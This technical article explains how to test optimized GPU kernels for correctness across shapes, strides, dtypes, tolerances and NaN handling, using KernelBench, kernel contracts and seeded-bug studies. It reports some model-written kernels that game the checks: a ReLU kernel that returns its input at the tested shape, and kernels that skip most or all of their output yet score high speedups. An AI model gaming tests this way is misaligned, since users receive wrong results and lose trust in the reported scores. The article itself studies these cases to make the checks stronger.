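# Testing optimized kernels for correctness across shapes, number formats and edge cases

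## Optimized kernels and the usual correctness check

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that runs thousands of threads, or small streams of instructions, at once. A kernel is a function that a program runs across many of those threads. A neural network runs as a long series of kernels. For example, one multiplies two matrices, the next adds a bias, and another normalizes the rows. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, includes kernels for the standard operations, and engineers write faster replacements when the time saved justifies the effort. Language models now write them too.

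An optimized kernel is useful only if it computes what the original computed. Engineers usually check this by differential testing, in which they run the new kernel and a trusted, slower program on the same input and compare the outputs. The trusted program, often a few lines of PyTorch, is called the reference implementation. The hard part is choosing the inputs. Because of how a GPU divides up work, a kernel can match its reference at one matrix size and fail at the next.

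### Threads, blocks and the tail

The CPU launches a kernel as a grid of blocks. Every block holds the same number of threads, at most 1,024 in NVIDIA's CUDA system (Martínez and Sorensen, *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, 2026). All the threads run the same code. Each one calculates its index (block number times block size, plus its position in the block) and uses it to select which output to compute.

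Suppose a kernel adds two lists of 1,000 numbers, using one thread per number and 256 threads per block. Three blocks cover only 768 numbers, so the program has to launch four, which gives 1,024 threads. The code must check that each thread's index is below 1,000, or the last 24 threads would read and write memory past the end of the lists.

Faster kernels usually work in tiles. A block copies a rectangular piece of a matrix into fast on-chip memory and reuses it many times. If a dimension is not a multiple of the tile size, the last tile is only partly full. The kernel handles this partial tile, called the tail, with a mask that marks which positions really exist. The mask has to block writes to the other positions and fill in the missing elements with a value that doesn't affect the result. Zero works for a sum but not for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that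 add up to 1 by computing e^x for each number and dividing by the total. Since e^0 = 1, every position padded with zero adds 1 to the total. With tiles of 256, a row of 1,000 elements has 24 padded positions, so its total is too large by 24, while a row of 1,024 has no tail and comes out right.

### Shape, stride, dtype and rounding

Kernels work on arrays called tensors. A tensor's shape is the list of its dimensions, such as 4096 by 256. Memory is one-dimensional, so each tensor also has strides, which give the distance in memory between neighboring elements along each dimension. A 2 by 3 matrix stored row after row without gaps is contiguous and has strides (3, 1), because moving down one row means moving three places in memory and moving across one column means moving one.

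PyTorch can transpose that matrix without moving any data by describing the same six numbers as a 3 by 2 matrix with strides (1, 3). If the stored numbers are 1 to 6, the transposed rows are (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). A kernel that ignores the strides and assumes contiguous rows reads (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). The shape is right, but four of the six values are in the wrong place.

The dtype is the number format of the elements. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps about seven significant decimal digits. The 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16 are less precise but faster. fp16 keeps about three digits, and bf16 keeps slightly fewer but covers the same range of magnitudes as fp32. All three formats round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, fp16 can represent only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives a result that rounds back to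 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

A parallel kernel sums tiles separately and then combines the partial sums, so it almost never adds numbers in the same order as the reference. *CUDA-L2* (2025), a project that trains a model to write matrix multiplications, cites this as the reason that requiring identical outputs is unworkable on a GPU. The reference is also not necessarily more accurate than the kernel. Results can differ further because recent NVIDIA chips can run fp32 multiplications in a faster mode called TF32, which cuts the stored fraction of each input from 23 bits to 10. By default, PyTorch leaves this mode off for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions. A test therefore has to allow some difference, called its tolerance.

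### Why a speedup reward leans on the check

Systems that generate kernels need a score to train on or to select by. *ConCuR* (2025) writes a common one in a single line:

speedup = (T_Torch / T_kernel) × 1[correct]

A kernel that passes the correctness check scores the reference's running time divided by its own, and a kernel that fails scores 0. For example, if the PyTorch reference takes 2 milliseconds and a passing kernel takes 1, the kernel scores 2.

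The first factor does not depend on the output, so a kernel can raise it by skipping necessary work, and a kernel that does nothing has the shortest running time of all. Only the second factor prevents this. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports 22 kernels by the GPT-5.6 model whose speedups held up under stricter checks, with a median speedup of 1.235 and a maximum of 3.057. Another generated kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output, yet passed the standard check with a score of 283. That kernel appeared without anyone training a model against the score, but a training run that did so would reward it about ninety times as much as the fastest of the 22.

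The standard correctness check comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. In early 2025, the best models produced correct kernels that were faster than PyTorch (p = 1) on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Passing the check has since become routine. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, an agent system, produced kernels that passed on all 250 tasks. Systems now differ in speed, and every speed comparison assumes that kernels that pass the check are correct.

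### KernelBench's check, step by step

Each task contains a reference PyTorch class, Model, and a function that creates its inputs. The language model writes a replacement class, ModelNew.

1. The input function creates tensors of the one shape written into the task and fills them with random values.
2. Model and ModelNew both run on those tensors.
3. The program confirms that the two outputs have the same shape, then compares them with PyTorch's allclose function.
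4. It repeats this with fresh random values, and the kernel must pass every time.
5. It times both classes, taking the mean of 100 runs in the original paper.

For outputs x and y, allclose requires of every pair of elements that

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed allowance, and rtol is the relative tolerance, which grows with the size of the value. If one element is out of bounds, the whole tensor fails. For y = 100, the allowance is 1.01 when both tolerances are 0.01, and 0.0101 when both are 0.0001. For values near zero only atol matters, so with an atol of 0.01 a correct answer of 0.001 and a wrong answer of 0 count as equal. *MKEvolve* (2026), a framework for generating kernels, describes y as the reference output. The KernelBench code that Agarwal and colleagues quote reverses the arguments, so the allowance scales with the new kernel's output.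 At tolerances this small, the two orders almost always give the same result.

Published accounts of KernelBench disagree about its tolerances, mostly because the tolerances changed. In its announcement of the original release, *KernelBench*, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab sets atol and rtol to 0.01 and calls this threshold generous, meant to allow for changes of precision and different algorithms. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) uses the same figure for the check in use at the time of the KernelBench paper. Later code sets the tolerance by dtype, with 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for fp16 and bf16. Martínez and Sorensen ran their tests on version 0.1, the benchmark's revised release, and report the stricter fp32 figure. On 2,638 generated kernels, *A Contract-Grade Verifier* found that the old threshold accepted 93.7% and the new one 84.6%.

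The number of random draws has stayed at five. The original announcement and the paper both give this number, and Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a port of version 0.1 to an open-source evaluation library, uses five draws by default and requires all of them to pass. However, Martínez and Sorensen describe a single draw for the softmax task in version 0.1, and *ConCuR* also describes one random input. These accounts probably differ because the number of draws is a setting that anyone running the evaluation can lower. A paper that reports "KernelBench correctness" should therefore give its number of draws along with its tolerance.

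Version 0.1 also changed the inputs. According to its release notes, *KernelBench v0.1* from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, many of the old tasks finished within microseconds, so launching a kernel took much longer than running it. The lab enlarged the tensors until most tasks took between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100 GPU. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Each task still has only one shape. The release also added a function that draws values from several distributions, but users have to switch it on. Otherwise each task keeps its own distribution, which is normal in some tasks and uniform between 0 and 1 in others.

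Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five draws are enough by running 100 generated kernels on five inputs and again on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 produced wrong values every time, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some draws and failed on others. This is decent evidence that more draws of the same kind would add little, but it isn't evidence about other shapes, because each kernel's draws all had the same shape. KernelBench is typical in fixing the shape. Sarkar (2026) notes in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* that benchmarks differ in how many inputs they use but keep shape, dtype and tolerance fixed for each kernel.

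### A matrix multiplication that is right at 4096 by 4096

Martínez and Sorensen present a textbook kernel that shows how testing a single shape can miss a bug. The kernel multiplies an M by K matrix by a K by N matrix, and each thread computes one of the M·N elements of the result. The program launches M·N/1024 blocks of 1,024 threads, using integer division, which drops any remainder. The kernel does not check for threads beyond the end of the result.

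KernelBench's first task is square matrix multiplication, and it checks only 4096 by 4096 matrices. At that size, M·N is 16,777,216, and dividing by 1,024 gives exactly 16,384 blocks, so every output has a thread.

Let M = N = 33. The result has 1,089 elements, and 1089/1024 rounds down to 1, so one block runs and its threads compute elements 0 to 1,023. Element 1,023 is the first entry of the second-to-last row. The kernel never writes the other 32 entries of that row or the 33 entries of the last row, 65 outputs in total. At 1000 by 1000, it misses 576 outputs out of a million. At 31 by 31, the division gives zero blocks and the kernel does not run.

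Fixing the kernel requires both rounding the block count up and adding a bounds test. With rounding alone, the 33 by 33 case would launch 2,048 threads, and the 959 threads with no output to compute would write outside the matrix. The vector-addition example that KernelBench includes in its prompts rounds up and tests bounds.

Testing more random matrices at 4096 by 4096 cannot expose the fault, because the number of blocks depends on M and N, not on the values in the matrices. Even a test at a shape that triggers the fault could miss it, because unwritten outputs keep whatever was in that memory before. The version 0.1 notes describe kernels that computed nothing and still passed because their output memory held the answer the reference had just computed.

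### Bugs, specializations and partial kernels

Whether the textbook kernel is wrong depends on what its author promised. If it was supposed to multiply matrices of any size, the missing remainder is a bug. If the author states that M·N must be a multiple of 1,024 and the program rejects anything else, it is a shape-specialized kernel, meaning one that is correct, or fast, only at certain shapes.

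Specializing a kernel for one shape lets it fix its loop lengths at compile time, reserve exactly the on-chip memory it needs and load data in wide, aligned chunks. The Stanford lab checked only the given shapes because it wanted cheap, specialized kernels and did not require them to generalize. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a stricter version of the benchmark, varies the input values but keeps the shapes fixed for the same reason. Martínez and Sorensen instead want tests to vary dimensions, types and layouts. Specialization is reasonable as long as someone documents the kernel's limits. Otherwise, a kernel that passed at 4096 by 4096 looks general to the next person who uses it.

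A partial kernel omits some of the required computation but passes because the check happens not to depend on the missing part. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a kernel written by GPT-5.5. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, and the test inputs were all between 0 and 1. When the input had the same shape as the test's, the kernel returned it unchanged, which gave a speedup of 374x. The shortcut applies only at that shape, so exposing the fault requires negative inputs there, and testing more shapes would not have caught it.

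Other partial kernels look more like mistakes than shortcuts. Agarwal and colleagues found one that applied softmax to separate chunks of 1,024 elements rather than whole rows of 393,216, so each row of its output added up to 384 instead of 1. The individual values were small enough to fall within the bf16 tolerance, and the kernel stood as the team's best result for two days.

KernelBench's check compares outputs at only one shape, so it passes the buggy multiplication, the same multiplication with its limits declared, and the ReLU kernel that returns its input. Telling the first two apart requires a written statement of the inputs the kernel must handle. The check would catch the third if it included an input that ReLU changes.

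## Deciding which inputs a kernel must handle

A kernel's contract is the set of inputs it must handle and the properties its output must have. Someone needs to write the contract before choosing tests, because a failure on an input outside it is not a bug. For example, if a training system tested a matrix multiplication kernel on 33 by 33 matrices when the contract excluded that size, it would penalize the model that wrote the kernel even though the kernel met its contract.

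Most kernels come without a written contract. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) lists four behaviors that all fit the claim that a kernel "supports FP8", an 8-bit number format. Any two of them differ by at least about 1%. The paper proposes a written contract with eight parts: an identifier, the operations covered, the allowed inputs, the required relation between the output and the reference, the tolerance, the reference itself, the test procedure, and the pattern of failures that reveals a violation.

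One of Veit's examples covers FlashAttention-3, a fast attention kernel that supports vectors of length 64, 128 or 256. The kernel must raise an error at any other length. The test tries each supported length and the lengths just below and above it, such as 63 and 65 for 64. Veit describes a violation in which the kernel accepts length 96 and returns wrong numbers without an error. The test's nine lengths don't include 96, so a tester should add it.

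The main decision is whether the kernel's contract should cover one shape, the shapes that real programs use, or everything the library's operator accepts.

### One fixed shape

A language model's layer sizes do not change after training, so an engineer writing a kernel for that model can treat them as constants, which can make the kernel much faster. *FlashInfer-Bench*, by Xing, Zhai and colleagues, compares kernels written by language models with those in FlashInfer, an established library for running language models. On a normalization step with rows of 4,096 elements, the best generated kernel ran 3.7 times as fast as the library's. The paper attributes the speedup to wide memory loads and unrolled loops, which the library's more general kernel does not fully exploit at small row sizes.

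A kernel that handles only some inputs is safe if other code keeps the rest away from it. FlashInfer-Bench includes a dispatcher that does this. Before the server starts, the dispatcher indexes the fastest validated kernel for each recorded case. On each call, it looks up the input's dimensions and runs the matching kernel, or the original implementation if there is no match.

A kernel's input shape may be only partly constant. FlashInfer-Bench labels each dimension `const` (fixed when the kernel compiles) or `var` (set by the workload). In one task, both dimensions of the 4096 by 4096 weight matrix are `const`, but the number of rows in the other matrix is `var` because it depends on how much text the server is processing. KernelBench fixes every dimension, including those that change from call to call in production.

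Models also make limited use of the freedom to specialize. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models for kernels at ten input sizes and told them the exact sizes. For matrix multiplication, up to 78% of the kernels used one of three values for the tiling parameters. An evaluation that fixes the shape may therefore lose generality without gaining much specialization.

A specialized kernel can still have a broad contract. *ForgeStencil* (2026), a system that writes kernels for updating grids of cells, adds separate branches for different shapes. Its kernels averaged a speedup of 4.11 on cubes and 4.04 on slabs and thin rectangles that the tuning had not targeted. Results were mixed in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), where kernels for layer normalization lost speed at new shapes but kernels for a block of an image network did not.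 These results measure speed, not correctness, and a contract can require correct results over a wide range of shapes while promising speed at only a few.

### Shapes recorded from real workloads

Recording the calls that real programs make helps testers focus on inputs that matter to users. The recordings also show how often each shape occurs and which combinations of arguments are used, which is hard to guess.

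To build their dataset, Xing and colleagues ran four open language models in SGLang, a widely used production serving engine, with its common settings. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, rather than from live traffic. The team saved full tensors where the values affect speed or correctness, such as the probabilities used to pick the next word. For other tensors, they saved the shapes and filled in seeded random numbers. After removing near-duplicates, they had 2,474 workloads for 79 kernel definitions. The few numerical errors they found in generated kernels came mainly from wrong padding at large shapes, which a test at one small shape would miss.

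*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded the shape, dtype and strides of 12.4 million calls. Merging identical calls left about 87,700 distinct cases. The team tests 582 of these, with at most five per operator: the smallest, median and largest problems, then the most frequent ones. They generate most input values artificially, but replay real tensors for operators whose work depends on those values.

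Although the kernels passed these cases, only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly in a full model without changes. Untested shapes may have caused some of the failures, but kernels can also fail because their interfaces don't match or because they conflict with the compiler.

According to *Triton for MTIA* (2026), Meta tested a compiler for its in-house AI chip, MTIA, on every distinct combination of operator, dtype, shapes and other arguments from ten internal models, rather than on a sample. About 94.5% of the combinations passed, and hardware limits explain most of the failures.

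These records include only what people have already run, so they may not include a new model with a different layer size, an unusually long prompt or an empty batch. If the contract covers only recorded shapes, the kernel needs a guard or a fallback for everything else.

### A full replacement for the library operator

A library's developers cannot know who will call an operator or with what shapes, so a kernel that replaces the operator for everyone has to accept whatever the original accepts. Meta PyTorch's *BackendBench*, a test suite for generated kernels, adopts this standard. Its developers reason that a kernel fit to merge into PyTorch's own code is far more likely to be correct. The suite's instructions also require each kernel to take exactly the same arguments as the operator it replaces.

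BackendBench draws its edge cases from two collections, FACTO and OpInfo, the second of which is part of PyTorch's own tests. According to PyTorch's guide to its test infrastructure, an OpInfo entry lists an operator's dtypes, sample inputs, expected exceptions and tolerances, and generic tests apply the same checks to many operators. *OpInfos FAQ* describes how developers write the function that produces the sample inputs, choosing the shapes and the range of values. The cases therefore reflect what those developers thought to include.

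The sample inputs also leave out some memory layouts. According to a PyTorch commit message, developers stopped creating non-contiguous tensors in the sample inputs and covered them in a separate test instead. The new test exposed five high-priority errors that had silently produced wrong results. A test suite that reuses only the sample inputs could miss such errors.

Meta PyTorch's *FACTO* generates inputs from written specifications. The specification for addition, for example, requires two tensors with compatible shapes, and FACTO generates combinations that meet this requirement. The specifications cover most of PyTorch's core operators. Developers based them on PyTorch's CPU kernels, so they contain nothing about a GPU kernel's tile sizes. FACTO also generates only valid inputs, so it does not test whether a kernel rejects invalid ones.

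BackendBench tests correctness broadly and measures speed on tensor shapes from real models. These shapes come from Meta PyTorch's *TorchBench* dataset, which holds operator calls from 155 models. The dataset records each tensor's shape, dtype and, where needed, strides, but not its values. The suite excludes random operators, operators that create or rearrange tensors, and artificial cases such as very large tensors.

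*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models can meet the full-replacement standard. Its system, TritorX, writes PyTorch operators for Meta's chip and aims for coverage rather than speed. It produced working kernels for 481 of 568 operators, which together passed more than 20,000 OpInfo tests. The 568 exclude operators that need complex numbers, random operators and operators with 900 or more tests, and the team tested only five dtypes. Adding inputs from production models exposed gaps that OpInfo had missed. *Created TorchCTS, a conformance test suite for testing backends* also reports that PyTorch's included tests were too light, and it presents a suite of over 19,000 tests.

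A kernel can safely support a subset of the inputs its operator accepts if a dispatcher reliably sends it only those inputs. Otherwise, the kernel should either handle everything the operator accepts or raise an error for inputs it doesn't support.

### Properties other than shape

A contract must also cover how the kernel calculates and what it does with unusual values. Veit's taxonomy groups twelve properties into four families: precision (PRC), ordering (ORD), compilation (CMP) and exceptional values (EXC).

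| Code | Property |
|---|---|
| PRC-01 | Running totals keep the precision that the kernel declares |
| PRC-02 | The method is numerically stable, so large inputs do not cause needless overflow |
| PRC-03 | Subnormals, the tiniest numbers a format can hold, follow a declared policy |
| PRC-04 | Scaling factors used in low-precision training do not change the result |
| ORD-01 | Adding numbers in a different order changes the result only within a stated bound |
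| ORD-02 | Repeated runs agree as closely as the kernel declares |
| ORD-03 | Splitting work across several chips does not change the result |
| CMP-01 | A kernel that combines several operations matches running them one by one |
| CMP-02 | Every tuning configuration gives the same result |
| CMP-03 | The kernel works at every shape it claims to support, not only the benchmarked ones |
| EXC-01 | NaN and infinity follow a declared policy |
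| EXC-02 | Out-of-range indices follow a declared policy |

All of these allow a stated tolerance where rounding requires one. The list helps a tester choose inputs because each property needs only certain tests. Veit calculates that testing 100 kernels in every combination of hardware, software version, precision, shape class and concurrency could require 90,000 configurations. Out-of-range indices, however, need testing on every hardware platform but at only one precision.

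The twelve-gate verifier in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reuses these codes, sometimes with different meanings, so the same code in two papers may not refer to the same test. For example, its EXC-02 tests subnormals.

### Inputs the reference cannot run

Automatically generated tests sometimes include an input that makes the reference itself fail. The kernel should neither pass nor fail such a test, because there is no right answer to compare its output with. Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier* marks these cases "not applicable" and never counts them against the kernel.

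The rule is fair, but it can hide how little a suite has tested. Shah and Shrestha ran seven of their own known-correct kernels through the verifier, and all passed. The test of new shapes did not apply to six of them, so the perfect score provides almost no evidence about shapes. A report should give the number of skipped cases next to the pass rate.

Zhang and colleagues apply a broader rule, dropping any test on which the reference raises an error or returns NaN or infinity. The rule removed only 2 of their 1,000 combinations of task and input distribution, but it means their suite never checks what a kernel does when the correct output is NaN.

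### When the reference returns NaN

NaN ("not a number") is the value that floating-point arithmetic produces for undefined results such as 0/0. Most operations on a NaN give another NaN, so it spreads through a calculation, but a kernel can stop the spread by accident. For example, the obvious way to write ReLU in CUDA is fmaxf(x, 0), which returns the larger of x and 0. When x is NaN, fmaxf returns 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. If the task doesn't mention NaN, it is debatable whether this is a bug.

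Shah and Shrestha count it as an error when a kernel turns NaNs into ordinary numbers but the reference propagates them. In their view, the reference defines the correct behavior, and a drop-in replacement must match it even if someone might prefer the new behavior. Propagating NaNs also helps expose bugs. While developing their own kernels, they noticed two bugs because the resulting NaNs spread. If a kernel had turned those NaNs into ordinary numbers, training would have continued on corrupted data.

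Shah and Shrestha concede, however, that a kernel's author may never have intended to support such inputs. Established implementations also differ in how they handle NaNs. Veit cites a study which found that batch normalization on AMD hardware replaced NaNs with values interpolated from nearby data, and that reshaping a tensor on Apple hardware turned them into zeros. Benchmark requirements can also conflict. Xing and colleagues reject a deterministic kernel's output if it contains NaN or infinity, so a kernel that reproduces the reference's NaN would fail.

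Veit would let a kernel pass NaN through, mask it or raise an error, as long as its author declares which. That works for a new kernel with its own documentation, but a drop-in replacement should match the reference by default, because existing code may depend on the reference's behavior. For example, PyTorch's tool for 16-bit training skips an update when it finds NaN or infinity in the gradients. A reward should enforce this match only if the prompt asks for it.

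### A contract for row-wise softmax

Softmax shows how these decisions fit together. For a row x with largest element m, the stable formula is

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ − m)

The contract below is for a general replacement for PyTorch's softmax over the last dimension, with a few declared limits.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Rank | 1 to 4 dimensions |
| Row length | Every length from 0 to 65,536 |
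| Total size | Fewer than 2³¹ elements |
| Dtype | fp32, fp16 or bf16, with totals in fp32 and output in the input's dtype |
| Strides | Any valid strides, including transposed and sliced inputs |
| Output | A new contiguous tensor of the same shape, with the input left unchanged |
| Empty tensors | Return an empty tensor of the same shape |
| Finite values | Any finite row gives a finite result |
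| Negative infinity | Gives 0 if every other element is finite or negative infinity and at least one is finite |
| NaN, positive infinity, or a row of only negative infinities | The whole row becomes NaN and other rows are unaffected |
| Anything else | Raise an error |

The requirement on finite values rules out the simpler formula that does not subtract m. For the row (1000, 1000), e^1000 is too large for fp32, so the simple formula gives infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN. Subtracting m first gives the correct answer, (0.5, 0.5).

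Empty tensors need separate code that returns before the kernel launch, because launching a CUDA kernel with zero blocks fails. For unusual strides, the kernel can either read the elements where they are or first copy them into a contiguous tensor, but the copying then counts toward its running time.

Infinities occur in ordinary use. Attention layers put negative infinity at positions that the model should ignore, and softmax turns them into zeros, so (0, −∞, 0) becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5). If a row contains only negative infinities, then m is also negative infinity, and subtracting m from each entry gives NaN. Some attention kernels deliberately return zeros for such a row. An author who prefers this behavior can put it in the contract, but then has to change the reference to match.

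The test is fair only if the prompt includes all of these requirements. If the prompt shows only the reference code and one tensor size, a kernel that handles only that size is a reasonable answer. Hammond and colleagues gave their models little more than PyTorch's documentation for the operator and three worked examples. However, each attempt allowed up to 15 model calls, with failed tests returned as feedback, so the feedback could reveal requirements missing from the prompt, which is impossible with a single call.

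The prompt does not have to reveal the test cases. Veit recommends testing at held-out shapes within the range that the kernel claims to support, which works only if the prompt gives the range and not the list. A suitable prompt for this contract would be:

> Write a replacement for torch.softmax(x, dim=-1). Accept fp32, fp16 and bf16 tensors with 1 to 4 dimensions, fewer than 2³¹ elements and any valid strides. Rows may have 0 to 65,536 elements, and the tensor may be empty. Add up each row in fp32. Return a new contiguous tensor with the input's shape and dtype, and do not change the input. Match PyTorch's results for infinities and NaN. Raise an error for any other input. We will measure speed on bf16 tensors of 8,192 by 4,096 and check correctness at other shapes too.

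By naming the timed shape, the prompt lets the model write a fast branch for it and a slower, general path for everything else.

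## Choosing shapes and memory layouts

The softmax contract allows any row length from 0 to 65,536, up to four dimensions and any valid strides. Nobody can run every combination, so a test suite needs a way to generate valid inputs and a rule for picking the ones most likely to expose a bug.

### Generating shapes from a schema

An operator's inputs usually must have compatible shapes. To multiply A by B, the number of columns in A must equal the number of rows in B. If a generator drew those two numbers independently from 1 to 4,096, only one pair in 4,096 would match, and the reference would reject the rest.

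A schema solves this by naming the dimensions that tensors share. Sarkar describes a generator whose schema for matrix multiplication has dimensions M, K and N, and declares A as M by K, B as K by N and the output as M by N. For each test, the generator picks one value per dimension from a list and builds every tensor from those values. If it picks M = 3, K = 256 and N = 7, then A is 3 by 256 and B is 256 by 7. Every draw is valid because the tensors use the same value for each shared dimension. The draws come from a stored seed, so anyone can rerun a failing test exactly. The tool can also shrink a failing input. For one softmax bug, it reduced the input to a single row of three fp16 numbers.

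Some input shapes must satisfy constraints beyond having equal dimensions. In many attention layers, for example, the number of query heads must be a multiple of the number of key heads. A generator can pick the number of key heads and the multiplier, then multiply them to get the number of query heads.

Tests should usually give differently named dimensions different values. An M by N output in row-major order stores entry (i, j) at position i·N + j. A kernel that mistakenly uses i·M + j still gets the correct position when M = N, so KernelBench's square matrix task cannot expose the mistake, but a 2 by 3 output can.

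### Why uniform sampling is weak

Suppose a kernel fails only when M = 1. The probability that 100 uniform draws from 1 to 4,096 include M = 1 is

1 − (4095/4096)^100 ≈ 0.024

or about 2.4%. Reaching 95% would take about 12,300 draws. Sarkar's generator instead picks from short lists such as {1, 3, 7, 256, 1025}. Each draw then has a one in five chance of picking 1, and eight draws find the fault with a probability of 83%. The gap widens if the fault needs both M = 1 and N = 1. A uniform draw hits that case once in 16.8 million tries, and a draw from the lists hits it once in 25.

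Uniform sampling easily finds some faults. With tiles of 64, for example, 63 of every 64 lengths leave a partial tile, so a kernel that always mishandles partial tiles will soon fail. Uniform sampling misses faults that occur only at isolated sizes, but a tester can often guess those sizes from how kernels divide up their work.

| Size | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| 0 | A launch with zero blocks, or output that the kernel never writes |
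| 1 | Rounding down to zero blocks, or code that drops dimensions of size 1 |
| A power of two and its neighbors, such as 255, 256 and 257 | A full tile, a tile with one element missing, and a tail of one element |
| A prime | Code that assumes the tile size divides the dimension |
| Several tiles and a remainder | Errors in combining tiles, which a single tile cannot show |
| Very large | Too many blocks, or an index too big for a 32-bit integer |

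Inputs with a dimension of size 0 need care because the correct output is not always empty. For example, summing the columns of a 0 by 5 matrix gives five zeros. PyTorch's *[MPS] Fixes in backward functions of the MPS ops*, a set of corrections to its code for Apple GPUs, includes a fix for this case.

*AutoKernel* (2026), a system in which an agent repeatedly rewrites a kernel to make it faster, tests both ordinary and boundary sizes. Its test program runs 8 to 10 input configurations in three data types, then tries dimensions of 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097 to look for masking and tail errors. For example, 1,537 is one element more than three tiles of 512.

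### The softmax tail bug

A wrong fill value causes the softmax error described earlier. In Triton, a Python-based language for GPU kernels, the programmer chooses this value. *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) explains that it replaces each element the mask excludes when a program loads a block. For softmax, it should be −∞, because e^(−∞) = 0, but the buggy kernel uses 0, so each padded position adds e^0 = 1 to the total.

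Take the row (−1, −2, −3) and a block of four, which leaves one padded position.

| | Fill with −∞ | Fill with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.553 | 0.553 + 1 = 1.553 |
| First output | 0.368 / 0.553 = 0.665 | 0.368 / 1.553 = 0.237 |
| Sum of the three outputs | 1 | 0.356 |

The stable formula first subtracts the row's largest element, which scales every term equally and leaves these outputs unchanged. If the row and the block both have 256 elements, there is no padding, so both versions give the same answer.

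A test with the right row length can still miss the bug. For the row (9, 8, 7), the correct total is about 12,181, and adding 1 changes the first output only from 0.66524 to 0.66519, which is within a tolerance of 0.0001. Shape tests therefore also need input values that make the error larger than the tolerance.

### Sarkar's seeded bugs

In June 2026, Sarkar tested the schema-based generator on 24 small kernels, some in Triton and some simple CPU stand-ins. Fifteen were correct controls. Sarkar put one bug into each of the other nine, choosing mistakes that earlier work had documented in generated kernels:

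- three activation functions with a wrong or missing constant
- two normalizations without their square root
- two versions of the softmax tail bug
- a matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total instead of adding to it
- an attention kernel that does not scale its scores

Sarkar ran each kernel on 30 generated inputs per dtype, about 1,440 tests in all, and compared the outputs with a 64-bit reference. The tests caught all 9 buggy kernels and passed all 15 controls. Sarkar then added a correct and a buggy version of flash attention, which processes attention in blocks, and repeated the experiment on five GPU models, from the consumer RTX 3060 to the H100. On every GPU, the tests caught all 10 buggy kernels and passed all 16 controls.

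Sarkar chose both the bugs and the lists of sizes, so the perfect score does not predict how many bugs the method would find in kernels from a real model. Many of the bugs also have little to do with shape. The normalizations missing a square root failed on all 30 inputs reported for them, while the two buggy softmax kernels failed on 10 and 13 of 30.

Sarkar also reports that a conventional check at one shape passed all nine buggy kernels, and partly blames loose tolerances. This result is hard to accept as a measure of how well KernelBench catches bugs, because one of the nine bugs drops a factor of 0.5 from the GELU activation function. That doubles the output, and KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 would reject the error on most ordinary inputs.

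### Seven ways to choose test inputs

Sarkar's second study that month, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), is more useful for designing a suite because it compares ways of choosing inputs. Sarkar ran the same 26 kernels under seven strategies, with eight inputs per kernel and strategy, for 1,456 tests. Ten of the kernels were buggy and 16 were correct, so each strategy had 80 chances to catch a buggy kernel and 128 to reject a correct one.

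| Strategy | Inputs | Buggy runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Default sizes; zeros, tiny, huge, infinite and NaN values | 79 of 80 (99%) | 120 of 128 (94%) |
| NaN-injected | Default sizes; 5% of values become NaN, infinity or 0 | 75 (94%) | 93 (73%) |
| Boundary | Sizes 1, 3 and 7 | 62 (78%) | 0 |
| fp32 only | Default sizes | 59 (74%) | 0 |
| fp16 only | Default sizes | 59 (74%) | 3 (2%) |
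| Default | A mix of boundary and ordinary sizes | 57 (71%) | 0 |
| Regular | Sizes 128, 256 and 512 | 51 (64%) | 0 |

The top two strategies raise false alarms because Sarkar's checker fails any output containing NaN, even when the reference also returns NaN. A check that rejects 94% of correct kernels is useless as a reward, so Sarkar recommends using boundary sizes to accept or reject kernels, and keeping the adversarial values for diagnosis until the checker is fixed.

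The advantage of boundary sizes in the ranking comes entirely from the two softmax kernels, where they caught the bug in 13 of 16 runs, compared with 5 for the default mix and none for the regular sizes. On the other eight buggy kernels, boundary sizes caught the bug in 49 of 64 runs, slightly fewer than the regular sizes (51) or the default mix (52).

They did especially badly on the attention bug, catching it in 25% of runs, against 50% for the default mix. Attention compares a query with every key, divides each score by √D, where D is the length of the vectors, and applies softmax to the scores. The buggy kernel skips the division, which changes nothing when D = 1. It also changes nothing when there is only one key, because softmax gives that key a weight of 1 whatever its score. Very small shapes can therefore hide this bug completely, and in the first study it appeared only when D was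 at least 8.

The flash attention bug also requires more than one block of keys to appear, because the kernel fails to rescale its running total when a later block contains a new largest score. Sarkar's totals imply that boundary sizes caught this bug in one run of eight, compared with three of eight for the default mix.

The percentages count runs that caught a bug, but a real suite rejects a kernel after one failure. By that standard, the boundary and default strategies each caught all ten bugs, while the regular sizes missed both softmax bugs. The gap between 57 and 62 runs is also small enough that it may be chance, since the two single-dtype strategies caught bugs in two more runs than the default while using the same size lists.

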